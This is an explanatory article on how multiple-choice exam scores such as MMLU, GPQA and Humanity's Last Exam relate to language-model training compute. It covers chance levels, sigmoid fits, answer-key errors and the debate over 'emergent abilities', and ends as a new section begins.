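# Exam benchmark scores as a function of training compute

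## Exam scores, chance level and training compute

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) to improve the predictions. Since about 2020, researchers have also tested these models with multiple-choice exams in subjects such as chemistry, law and history. When they plot exam scores against the amount of computation used to train each model, the small models lie along a flat line at the score expected from random guessing. Scores climb as training computation increases, then level off near the top of the scale, which gives the curve an S shape. Developers and forecasters use the curve to estimate how much a larger training run would raise scores. They disagree about why it starts flat, partly because of what the axes measure.

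### The exam score

The exam in most of these plots is Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered 15,908 questions from freely available sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. The questions fall into 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options with one correct answer. The test proper has 14,079 questions, at least 100 per subject. The rest serve as worked examples or for tuning. (The copy that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, use for their evaluation standard has 14,042, a difference too small to matter here.)

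Most points on the curve come from base models, which have been pretrained on text but not tuned further. A base model only continues text, so the exam has to be written as a text to continue. The prompt used by Hendrycks and colleagues names the subject, gives up to five solved questions, then presents the question to be answered with its four lettered options, and ends with "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, and the grader takes the most probable of A, B, C and D as the model's answer.

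Suppose the model gives 6% to A, 9% to B, 5% to C and 4% to D, with the other 76% spread over tokens that are not answer letters at all. Its answer is B. If B is correct it earns the full mark, and it would earn no more if the 9% were 90%. (Gu and colleagues also score small models without letters, by how probable each answer's text is.)

The chance level on an exam with four answer choices per question is 25%, the average score from random guessing. A model that always answers "C" also scores about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. A model that knows none of the answers should therefore score about 25%, and one that knows half and guesses the rest should score about 62.5%.

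Luck moves a guesser's score around that level. For $n$ questions and a guessing probability $p$, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.25$, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points on a subject of 100 questions, so about one guesser in twenty will score below 16.5% or above 33.5%. Over the whole test it is 0.4 points. A small model's 30% in college chemistry is thus poor evidence that it knows any chemistry, whereas 30% on all of MMLU would be more than ten standard errors above guessing. A guesser should also score more than two standard errors above 25% on one or two of the 57 subjects, so a small model's best subject may reflect only luck.

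The strongest models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025 (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*), and researchers have moved to harder tests with different chance levels. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) discarded 5,886 MMLU questions that most of a panel of eight small models could answer, added new ones from science sites and college exams, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong answers. Of its 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, 83% have ten options and the average is 9.47, so random guessing scores about 11%.

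GPQA also has four options per question and a 25% chance level, but it is much smaller. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), domain experts wrote its 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most reports use the Diamond subset, the hardest 198. The standard error at chance on 198 questions is 3.1 percentage points. Top scores are also close to the maximum. The best score on *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from the evaluation company Vals AI, was 95.45% on September 1, 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

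Phan and colleagues moved further from the multiple-choice format with Humanity's Last Exam. Only 24% of its 2,500 questions offer options, always five or more, and the rest require an exact answer that a blind guess will almost never match. Guessing therefore scores under 5% (a fifth of 24% is 4.8%). Models can score even lower, since the organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. In the first round of results, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, scored 2.7%.

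Formatting errors can also push a model's score below chance. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, gives no credit on GPQA Diamond for answers that do not follow the required form, so a model that formats badly can score under the 25% chance level even if it knows the answers. Wang and colleagues instead pick a random option for the model in such cases, so those answers score at chance on average. The problem does not arise when the grader uses the model's probabilities for the answer letters directly, as on the original MMLU.

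### Training compute

The horizontal axis counts arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point, and a model's training compute is the total number of them in its training run. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is the speed of a chip.) Anyone who knows how many parameters $N$ a model has, and how many tokens $D$ it trained on, can estimate the total:

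$$C \approx 6ND$$

The factor of six comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass, which predicts a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum, for two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, adding about four per parameter.

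The estimate $6ND$ leaves out some smaller parts of the computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the text in view. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted all the operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times $6ND$.

The main product of that work was Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, give its training data as 1.34 trillion tokens, so

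$$C \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.34 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which matches the figure in their table of models. The formula is also handy for catching slips. The same table has a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, trained on 850 billion tokens, at $2.65 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and six times the product is ten times that.

Early plots often had the number of parameters on this axis instead of training compute. That worked while developers trained models of every size on about the same amount of text, but it stopped working with Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with roughly as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, using a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%, so ranking them by number of parameters gets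 the order wrong.

Later developers raised the ratio of training tokens to parameters further. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens. The model has as many parameters as Chinchilla but used about eleven times the compute. Compute doesn't fully determine exam scores either, since Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same amount and scored 7.6 points apart. It is still the best single predictor available, and the scatter around the curve partly reflects how well each developer used its compute.

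Plots of exam scores against training compute use a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step multiplies compute by ten. Wei and colleagues list models from $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP (the smallest of Google's LaMDA models, with 2.1 million parameters) to $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ (Google's PaLM 540B). On an ordinary axis one metre long, with PaLM at the far end, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 would be nine millimetres from zero and the smallest LaMDA about a thousandth of a millimetre. On the logarithmic axis, the range spans almost six steps, and every doubling of compute covers 0.3 of a step.

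### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, developers train a model to lower its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token, rather than to pass exams. If the model gave probability $q$ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln q$ nats. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 10.8 if the model spread probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary. The last figure is chance level for the loss, and even quite small models do much better than that.

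Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with a good split of compute between model size and data, loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of about −0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, a cut of about 11%. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude in their experiments.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the exercise with more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

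$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that with a formula of this shape, the loss above 1.69 falls as a power of compute, provided the developer always picks the best mix of model size and data. With these numbers the exponent is 0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.69. For Hoffmann and colleagues' recommended models, the formula gives a loss of 2.58 at $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, 2.13 at $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ and 1.80 at $1.3 \times 10^{26}$.

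Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would make both a little over three times larger. Hoffmann's result prevailed and led to a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this rule only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who also pays to run the model has reason to train a smaller one for longer, which is one explanation for models like Llama 3 70B.

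*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law relating loss to training compute as a local empirical model, whose slope can change from one training regime to another. The exact loss values also depend on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. Within one training recipe, though, loss changes smoothly enough with compute that developers can forecast it before the run.

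Exam scores do not change with training compute the way loss does, as the GPT-3 models show. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on MMLU with five worked examples. The loss figures below are calculated from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, not measured by OpenAI. GPT-3 was trained on different text from the models used to fit that formula, so only the differences between rows are very informative.

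| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss by formula (nats) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 2.19 | 25.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 24.9% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.09 | 26.0% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.00 | 43.9% |

The loss drops by 0.10 from the first row to the third, but the score stays at chance. From the third row to the fourth, the loss drops by another 0.09 and the score rises by 18 points. Two of the small models score about a point above 25%, which is more than random guessing would usually give, but this could happen if they consistently favored one letter and that letter was correct slightly more often than the others.

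This is puzzling because both columns come from the same next-token probabilities. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed those probabilities through the grading, question by question, for five model families and twelve benchmarks. They started with the log-probability a model gives the correct answer, the quantity closest to the loss. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that the available options summed to one, as a multiple-choice grader in effect does. Converting the results to right or wrong lowered the correlations again.

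Their explanation is that more compute reliably makes the correct answer more probable but also shifts the probabilities of the three or so wrong options. A model gets the question right only if the correct answer is the most probable. This accounts for much of the unpredictability, but it is not enough to predict at what compute scores should move away from 25%, or how fast. The four GPT-3 models do not settle this either, because there is no model in the fourteenfold compute gap between the 13-billion and 175-billion models, and a sudden jump and a steady climb would produce the same two scores.

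## The S-shaped curve of score against compute

To estimate the score of a model that nobody has trained, such as one in the gap between the 13-billion and 175-billion GPT-3 models, researchers fit a formula to the scores they have. The usual choice is the sigmoid, a standard S-shaped curve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, write it as

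$$\text{score} = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so $z = 23$ for a model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is 0.

### Floor, height, midpoint and slope

The floor $y_0$ should be the chance level, 0.25 on a four-option exam. The height $L$ is how far the curve rises above the floor, so the score levels off at $y_0 + L$. This ceiling is 1 only if the answer key is correct for every question and a large enough model could answer them all.

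The midpoint is the compute at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling. The input to $\sigma$ is 0 there, so $z = -a/\beta$. (The number $a$ means little by itself. For a midpoint of $10^{23}$ FLOP and $\beta = 1.5$, it is −34.5.)

The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly the score climbs. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where the score rises at a rate of $L\beta/4$ per tenfold increase in compute. With $L = 0.75$ and $\beta = 1.5$, that rate is 28 percentage points.

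The slope also fixes how much compute the climb takes. The curve has covered 10% of its height when $\sigma(t) = 0.1$, which means $e^{-t} = 9$ and $t = -\ln 9 = -2.197$. By symmetry it has covered 90% at $t = +2.197$. Each order of magnitude of compute adds $\beta$ to $t$, so the middle 80% of the rise takes

$$\frac{2 \ln 9}{\beta} \approx \frac{4.39}{\beta}\ \text{orders of magnitude}$$

For $\beta = 1.5$, this is 2.9 orders of magnitude, or about 850 times the compute. On a four-option exam with a ceiling of 100%, that increase raises the score from 32.5% to 92.5%.

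Such a curve rises smoothly through the point where it seems to leave the floor. If the score is 32.5% at some amount of compute, it is 26.8% with a tenth of that compute and 25.4% with a hundredth. On the full MMLU, the standard error of a guesser's score is 0.4 points, so 25.4% looks the same as guessing.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the highest scores that post-trained models reach at each level of compute, excluding the top few percent as possible outliers. They also tried a more flexible curve that only had to stay between 0 and 1 and never fall as compute increased. It fitted hardly any better on average across six benchmarks, so using the simpler sigmoid seems to sacrifice little accuracy.

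### Why an average over questions is S-shaped

An exam score is an average over many questions, and some are much harder than others. Psychologists who design tests for people have a standard way to model this, called item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a few numbers of its own. In the version with a guessing floor, as in *A Competence-aware Curriculum for Visual Concepts Learning via Question Answering* (2020), the probability of a correct answer to question $j$ is

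$$p_j = c_j + (1 - c_j)\,\sigma\big(k_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

The number $c_j$ is the chance of guessing correctly. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which the probability of a correct answer is halfway between $c_j$ and 1, and $k_j$ sets how sharply it rises around that point.

Plotting score against compute requires knowing how ability depends on compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the ability of 6,612 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) on 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU. Ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The largest models had only one billion parameters, so applying this line to the strongest models is an extrapolation.

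If ability is linear in $z$, each question has its own sigmoid in $z$, with its own midpoint $m_j$ and slope $\beta_j$. The exam score is their average:

$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[c_j + (1-c_j)\,\sigma\big(\beta_j(z - m_j)\big)\Big]$$

(Truong and colleagues' own formula has no guessing floor, which is equivalent to setting every $c_j$ to zero.)

This average is roughly the fraction of questions whose midpoints the model has passed. If a few questions are very easy, a few very hard, and most in between, the average rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S. Questions spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty would give a nearly straight line with rounded ends, and questions in a few tight clusters of difficulty would give a staircase.

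Suppose an exam has three equal groups of four-option questions, with midpoints at $10^{22}$, $10^{23.5}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP. Every question has a slope of 3, a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Easy group | Middle group | Hard group | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20.5 | 25.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| 10^22 | 62.5% | 25.8% | 25.0% | 37.8% |
| 10^23.5 | 99.2% | 62.5% | 25.8% | 62.5% |
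| 10^25 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 62.5% | 87.2% |

Each group makes the middle 80% of its rise over 4.39/3, or about 1.5, orders of magnitude of compute, while the whole exam takes about 3.6. Fitting one sigmoid to the last column would give a slope of roughly 1.2, less than half the slope of any question. The exam score can therefore rise gradually even if models learn each question quite abruptly.

The average of three groups still rises a little unevenly. Its slope is about 20 points per order of magnitude of compute at $10^{22}$ and $10^{23.5}$, but only 13 halfway between them. More varied questions would make the slope more even.

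In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance researchers saw similar smoothing in progress as a function of the hours an AI agent works on a task. Progress on single tasks often came in long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over 134 tasks very closely followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of time. The fit improved steadily as they averaged over more tasks. Their mathematical argument for a single sigmoid holds only when the tasks' midpoints lie close together, and the three groups above do not meet that condition.

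Truong and colleagues also tested whether one ability number per model is enough. They estimated each model's ability from the easier questions in a benchmark, then used it to predict the curve on the harder ones without looking at the answers. The predictions were close, and ability estimated on ARC Easy, a set of easier school science questions, also predicted the curve on ARC Challenge. Their method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which they attributed to the questions in each benchmark being too similar in difficulty to separate strong models from weak ones.

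### A rival formula

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, start by taking guessing out of the score. If $Q$ is the accuracy and $Q_{\text{random}}$ the chance level, the chance-corrected accuracy is

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

This is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. For a model that either knows an answer or guesses evenly, $Q'$ is the share of answers it knows, so a score of 62.5% on a four-option exam becomes 0.5. They then fit

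$$-\log Q' = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive numbers that differ between benchmarks. They considered a plain power law for accuracy, but it bends only one way, whereas the scores on ARC Easy and HellaSwag curved upward at low compute and levelled off later. Taking the logarithm of accuracy gives an S with only two numbers to fit.

The rival curve is lopsided, with its steepest point at a $Q'$ of about 0.37 rather than 0.5. It leaves the floor more abruptly than the sigmoid and nears the ceiling more slowly. For example, when the sigmoid has $\beta = 1.5$, both curves pass through 32.5% and 92.5% at the same two levels of compute if $\alpha \approx 0.46$ and $A$ is chosen to match. At a tenth of the lower compute level, the sigmoid gives 26.8% and the rival 25.1%. At ten times the upper level, they give 98.2% and 97.3%. The gap is larger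 midway between the two points, where the sigmoid gives 62.5% and the rival 70.8%, though fitting the curves to real scores would shrink it.

The two forms also differ in their floors and ceilings. The sigmoid's are fitted to the data, whereas the rival fixes the floor at chance and the ceiling at 100%. Krajewski and colleagues measured the chance level for some tests by averaging the scores of ten tiny models trained with under $10^{17}$ FLOP. They got about 21.5% on ARC Challenge and 29% on ARC Easy, although nearly all the questions in both have four options, which would put chance near 25%. The choice of floor matters most for weak models. A score of 30% on ARC Easy corresponds to knowing about 7% of the answers if the floor is 25%, but only about 1% if it is 29%.

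When fitting the curve, they also excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy. That is sensible for forecasting, but it means their good fits are not evidence about the shape of the curve's flat start.

Scores in the middle of the range do little to show which S-shaped curve is right. The EdgeBench team compared several on their agent data, including the log-Gompertz, which is mathematically the same as Krajewski and colleagues' formula with an adjustable ceiling. The typical error was 0.390 points on a 100-point scale for the sigmoid and 0.402 for the log-Gompertz, against 0.717 for a straight line. The choice between S-shaped curves therefore hardly matters until someone extrapolates.

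### Finding the ceiling

The ceiling is hard to estimate from models that are still on the lower half of the curve. When the input to $\sigma$ is well below zero, $\sigma(t)$ is approximately $e^{t}$, and the sigmoid becomes

$$\text{score} \approx y_0 + L e^{a} e^{\beta z}$$

The height $L$ and the offset $a$ now appear only as the product $Le^{a}$. Doubling $L$ and lowering $a$ by 0.69 does not change the curve, so no amount of data in this range can distinguish a high ceiling from an early midpoint.

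The two curves become easier to tell apart higher up, but only slowly, because a small change in slope can offset much of the difference. Both in this table have a floor of 25%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 10^23, β = 1.5 | Ceiling 85%, midpoint 10^22.7, β = 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 28.6% | 28.4% |
| 10^22 | 38.7% | 39.4% |
| 10^23 | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| 10^24 | 86.3% | 78.7% |
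| 10^25 | 96.4% | 83.7% |

Up to $10^{23}$ FLOP, the curves stay within about a point of each other. Gopher and Chinchilla differed by 7.6 points at nearly the same compute, so real scores vary far too much to show which curve is right. At $10^{25}$ FLOP, the curves differ by 13 points.

Krajewski and colleagues added an adjustable ceiling to their formula. The fit put the ceiling at 77.6% for WinoGrande and 51% for WebQS, a test of factual questions. They judged both values "unlikely to be correct", because none of the models in the fit had come near a perfect score. The same two fits still predicted the scores of somewhat larger models to within about 1.2 and 0.3 points, respectively. Accurate predictions for somewhat larger models are therefore weak evidence that the fitted ceiling is correct.

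The problem also arises with compute spent on reinforcement learning after pretraining. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a sigmoid and a straight line against log compute both fit the observed scores well, but the straight line has no ceiling. One way around this is to choose the ceiling by hand. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), which fits accuracy against a model's loss on the task, does this by adding an invented data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy.

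### Wrong answer keys

A ceiling of 100% is slightly too high for most exams, because some of their questions are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have an error: 1.42% have the wrong answer in the key, 0.62% have no correct option, 1.54% have several correct options, and 2.91% have an unclear question or unclear options.

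A model with perfect knowledge loses less than 6.49 points to these errors, because it can still pick up marks on many of the faulty questions. It loses all 1.42 points where the key is wrong. Where no option is correct, it has to guess and loses three quarters of 0.62 points. Where the key accepts only one of two correct options, it loses half of 1.54 points. On the unclear questions, it might lose nothing, or as much as it would by guessing (2.2 points). The ceiling is therefore around 95% to 97%, and a researcher can put that figure into the formula instead of fitting it. A model could exceed this ceiling by memorising the faulty key from its training data.

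Errors are much more common in some subjects. The experts checked 100 virology questions and found errors in 57, including 33 with the wrong option marked as correct. The same arithmetic gives a ceiling of about 50% to 62% for virology scores. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on virology, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. Someone who saw only the first set of scores might conclude that virology is unusually hard for language models, or that more compute had stopped helping.

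Item response theory can represent a faulty key with one more number. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give each question its own ceiling $d_j$, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the key:

$$p_j = c_j + (d_j - c_j)\,\sigma\big(k_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

The ceiling of the whole exam is then the average of $d_j$ over its questions. They fitted this to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks (not including MMLU) and looked for questions on which stronger models agreed with the answer key less often than weaker ones. A panel of strong models judged that the key was wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. A low $d_j$ can also mean that the question is ambiguous or too hard for every model so far. The ceiling of a whole exam is difficult to fit from weak models for the same reason.

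The 6.49% applies only to MMLU. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) warns against assuming that MMLU's errors carry over to *MMLU-Pro*. The paper also reports a hand check of three suspicious questions in GPQA Diamond, which found independent support for a wrong key in only one. On a test of 198 questions, one wrong key lowers a score by about half a point. That is negligible for a model scoring 50%, but the best score on GPQA Diamond, 95.45%, means only nine wrong answers.

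## Emergent abilities and the exam evidence for them

Researchers have argued far more about the flat start of the curve than about its ceiling. In the best-known account of it, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". One of their main examples was scoring above chance on MMLU.

### The claim of 2022

That definition alone would fit any gradual improvement that starts from nothing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the argument also depends on two conditions missing from the definition. The rise has to be sharp, with scores staying near chance up to some critical amount of compute and then climbing well above chance. It also has to be unpredictable, so that nobody could have foreseen it by extending the trend of the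 smaller models. A change can meet one condition without the other. Water, for example, starts to boil abruptly, but at a predictable temperature.

Wei and Tay (2022) put the claim more strongly in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*. They wrote that performance on an emergent task "unpredictably surges" at a specific scale, and that no model improved smoothly on any of their three main examples: multi-step arithmetic, college-level exams (MMLU), and working out what a word means in context.

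The word-meaning test, Word in Context, is the best case for unpredictability because its flat curve misled researchers. With one worked example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Chinchilla failed the test too. Google then trained PaLM 540B, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, with about eight times the compute, and it scored above chance.

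Wei and colleagues adapted their definition of emergence from Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MMLU, who credited the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued in 1972 that the behavior of large collections of particles cannot be predicted by extrapolating from a few of them. Steinhardt's 2022 essay, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for sharp ones. Wei and colleagues used both terms for the same pattern. Much of the later dispute is about sharpness, which Steinhardt's definition does not require.

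In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, published earlier in 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues used MMLU to illustrate abrupt gains. They observed that a model's overall loss is predictable but its performance on a specific task may not be, much as a season's average weather is easier to predict than a single day's.

That analogy does not fit MMLU well, because the score is an average over thousands of questions and should rise gradually if they vary widely in difficulty. A sudden jump in the score would mean that most of the questions become answerable at about the same amount of training compute, or that they all depend on one skill, such as matching an answer to its letter.

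### How researchers use the word now

Four years later, the models in the original exam evidence are obsolete, but the word "emergent" is still in use. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, surveyed the literature and found that academics use the 2022 definition most often. The textbook treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats that definition and adds that other researchers dispute whether the abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also starts from the 2022 definition, but studies abilities that appear abruptly while a single model is training, and finds that the training step at which they appear is partly random.

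The term "emergent abilities" often has a looser meaning. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) describes it as a name for the general pattern that bigger models do better. Others apply it to anything a model learns in pretraining without being explicitly taught, whether or not the ability appears suddenly.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue for a stricter use of the term than any of these. They say that a system in physics or biology shows emergence when it reorganises so that a new, simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. For a language model, that would take evidence of new compact representations inside the network as well as good performance, so exam scores alone could not establish it. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard and conclude that an abrupt rise in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient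 for emergence.

### The gap between the tested models

The exam evidence comes from the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla model families. According to Wei and colleagues, the models in these families trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP or less do no better than guessing on MMLU, while those trained with 3 to 5 × $10^{23}$ FLOP do far better. The table below gives the two models on either side of the rise in each family. The compute figures come from Wei and colleagues, and the scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues and DeepMind's Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021).

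| Family | Last model near chance | Next model tested | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters, 2.31 × 10²² FLOP, 26.0% | 175 billion, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, 43.9% | 14-fold |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.28 × 10²² FLOP, 29.5% | 280 billion, 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP, 60.0% | 43-fold |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion, 8.47 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 25% | 70 billion, 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP, 67.6% | 66-fold |

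(The Chinchilla gap may be smaller. Wei and colleagues mark the small model's token count "[sic]", and if it trained on as much text as the other small Chinchillas, the gap is about 42-fold.)

The same pattern appears on RACE-h, a set of high-school reading comprehension questions, where the four Gopher models scored 27.2%, 26.0%, 30.6% and 71.6%, from smallest to largest. It also appears on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, where the largest GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% and the smaller ones stayed around 25%.

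However, the entire rise falls within a range of training compute that has no data. Even with the three families pooled, there are no MMLU scores between $2.31 \times 10^{22}$ and $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The same compute table includes models in this range (PaLM 8B at $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a 12-billion-parameter Anthropic model at $6.1 \times 10^{22}$, a LaMDA model at $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ and PaLM 62B at $2.9 \times 10^{23}$), but the MMLU comparison leaves them out.

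This is why the published thresholds differ. Wei and Tay say that MMLU scores become non-random above $10^{22}$ FLOP, whereas Wei and colleagues list the emergent scale for GPT-3 as $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is 31 times higher. The same data support both figures, since the first is near the bottom of the gap and the second is at the top.

A smooth curve fits the scores as well as a jump does. A sigmoid with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, a slope of 1.6 and a midpoint of about $10^{23.8}$ FLOP passes within one percentage point of all four Gopher scores on MMLU. The middle 80% of its rise spans 2.7 orders of magnitude of compute. The GPT-3 scores need a steeper curve, with a slope of about 2.8, but the middle 80% of that rise still spans more than a 30-fold increase in compute. The plots look more abrupt partly because they join the points with straight lines, which puts a corner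 at the last small model regardless of where the rise begins.

The small Gopher models also scored slightly above chance, at 25.7%, 27.3% and 29.5% from smallest to largest. On a test this long, 29.5% is far too high to be luck. Wei and colleagues count such models as no better than guessing, while Ganguli and colleagues call them "a little better than chance". The 2022 definition has no numerical cutoff that would settle the difference. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of tests, into emergent and non-emergent. Two of the team judged by eye what counted as "near-random" and kept only the labels they agreed on.

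Wei et al. (2022) did not claim that an ability needs any particular amount of compute, and they expected better data or training methods to lower the amount needed. As evidence, they cited 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B scored near chance but PaLM 62B scored above it, although PaLM 62B used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. They suggested that one reason might be PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's. Nobody had tested which difference mattered, because the experiment would cost too much.

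### Cross-entropy on BIG-Bench

Wei and colleagues also checked whether small models were improving in ways that accuracy did not measure. They chose six BIG-Bench tasks that looked emergent in the LaMDA family. Three required the model to write an answer (modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words), and the other three were multiple choice. On all six, models up to about $10^{22}$ FLOP scored close to what random guessing would give.

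They then replaced accuracy with cross-entropy, the same kind of measure as the pretraining loss, here calculated from the probability of the correct answer. They reasoned that if cross-entropy was also flat, the small models were not improving at the task, and if it fell, the models were improving in a way that accuracy did not show. Cross-entropy fell on all six tasks. On the three writing tasks it fell while the error rate was still nearly 100%, and it began falling faster at about the point where accuracy began to rise sharply.

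The result is harder to interpret on the choice tasks, which are closer to exams. There the average log-probability improved for the correct options, but also for the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. An example with two options shows how this can happen. Suppose a small model puts 99% on one option and 1% on the other, and picks the favourite at random. It is right half the time, and its average cross-entropy is

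$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01) \approx 2.31\ \text{nats}$$

A larger model that gives every option 50% is also right half the time if it breaks ties at random, but its cross-entropy is 0.69 nats. That is a 70% improvement, even though neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of the hidden progress on the choice tasks may therefore have come from models becoming less overconfident. Accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where the log-probabilities of right and wrong options began to separate.

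The cross-entropy curves showed progress that was hidden in the accuracy scores, but Wei and colleagues said the curves neither explained why accuracy began to rise sharply nor let them predict the scale at which it would. They did not run the cross-entropy analysis on MMLU.

### Absent, unmeasured or not forecast

Calling exam performance "emergent" could mean that small models lack the ability, that they have it but the test does not detect it, or that models gain it at a point nobody forecast. The exam evidence is different for each of these claims.

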